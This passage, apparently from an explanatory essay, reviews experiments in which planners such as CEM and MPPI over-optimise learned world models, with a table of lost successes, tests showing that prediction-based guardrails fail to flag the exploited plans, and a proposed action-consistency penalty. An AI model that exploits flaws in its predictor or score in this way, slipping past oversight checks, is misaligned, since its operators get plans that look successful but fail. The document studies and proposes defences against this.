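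Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that searching without gradients often doesn't avoid the problem, despite CEM's good result on the maze. They tested CEM and a related method, MPPI, on three publicly released world models. In the usual setting, CEM tried 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they ran the current plan in the simulator to see whether further planning helped.

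In a task called Wall, the agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. CEM's success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern of over-optimisation in language models, but their proxy was a model of human judgement, while the proxy here is a prediction.

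The table shows how many problems each planner solved after at least one round, and how many of those its final plan failed to solve.

| Task | Planner and world model | Share lost | Solved problems lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
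| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven of the 13 combinations that Tian and colleagues tested lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved. CEM lost none on PointMaze, which agrees with Agrawal and colleagues' finding of almost no gap on that maze task, but PointMaze is an unusually favourable case.

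Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the share of problems lost on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16% because almost all the actions in the harmful plans were already within that range. The planner had combined these actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The results also cast doubt on inspecting an agent's predictions before it acts. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for distinguishing failed plans from successful ones, using a measure on which 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the best score based on how unusual the prediction looked reached only 0.56 and 0.63. The model predicted a realistic future in which the agent reached its goal, so a guardrail checking that prediction would probably have found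 nothing wrong.

Their own remedy compares the planned actions with the predicted states. A small network estimates, from two consecutive predicted states, the actions that would connect them. These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sequences of five actions lead to the same place, so the network estimates only the sum of the actions. The planner adds a penalty when this estimate differs from the sum of the planned actions. If the planned actions add up to a small movement but the predicted states show the agent crossing the room, the penalty is large.

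This check raised CEM's success on Wall from 39% to 76%, whereas stopping at the best round would have achieved 56%. MPPI's success on the same task with JEPA-WM rose from 56% to 94%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time and required no retraining of the world model. On Wall, the harmful plans exploited incorrect position labels in the released training data. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%, so the labelling errors caused much of the problem on that task.

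These figures come from carrying out a complete plan without observing the results along the way. LeCun's agent would plan again after every action or every few actions, which can correct some mistakes. On Cube, CEM succeeded 70% of the time with replanning and 64% without, and the check raised the success rate with replanning to 81%. But Boney and colleagues point out that each new search usually starts from the previous plan, so the planner does more optimisation for each action and has more opportunity to exploit the model.

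### Which parts of the design remain untested

These experiments cover the central loop of LeCun's proposal, in which an agent predicts, scores and searches. They use simple costs, such as the distance to a goal image or the speed of a simulated runner. None of them includes a fixed intrinsic cost with social drives, a critic that learns from it, a configurator that changes the weights, or guardrails at several levels of planning. No test of the full design appears to be public as of December 2026.

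LeCun's 2024 slides list several of these gaps as problems to solve, including how to learn cost modules and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is inaccurate. In the *Dædalus* interview, he says future systems should be able to estimate how reliable their predictions are. Such estimates could help a planner avoid uncertain plans, but they would have to work better than the scores Tian and colleagues tried.

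There is a little evidence about guardrails. The reactor's planner exceeded the pressure limit even though its objective included a pressure target. Khattar and colleagues had a robot discard every action that an imperfect simulator predicted to be unsafe, and more unsafe actions got through as the number of proposals grew. A more direct test would give a planner an explicit guardrail on the whole predicted trajectory, then count the actual violations as the search gets longer. Researchers could run this test fairly easily in the simulators they already use.

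Testing Byrnes's main concern would require a different experiment. In the tests by Agrawal, Tian and their colleagues, the goal was correct and the errors were in the predictions. To study a flawed cost function, researchers could give a planner an accurate simulator and a learned score for something like human comfort, then ask people to judge the outcomes it chose. If the score kept improving while people rated the outcomes worse, a better world model would only help the agent exploit the flaws in the score.
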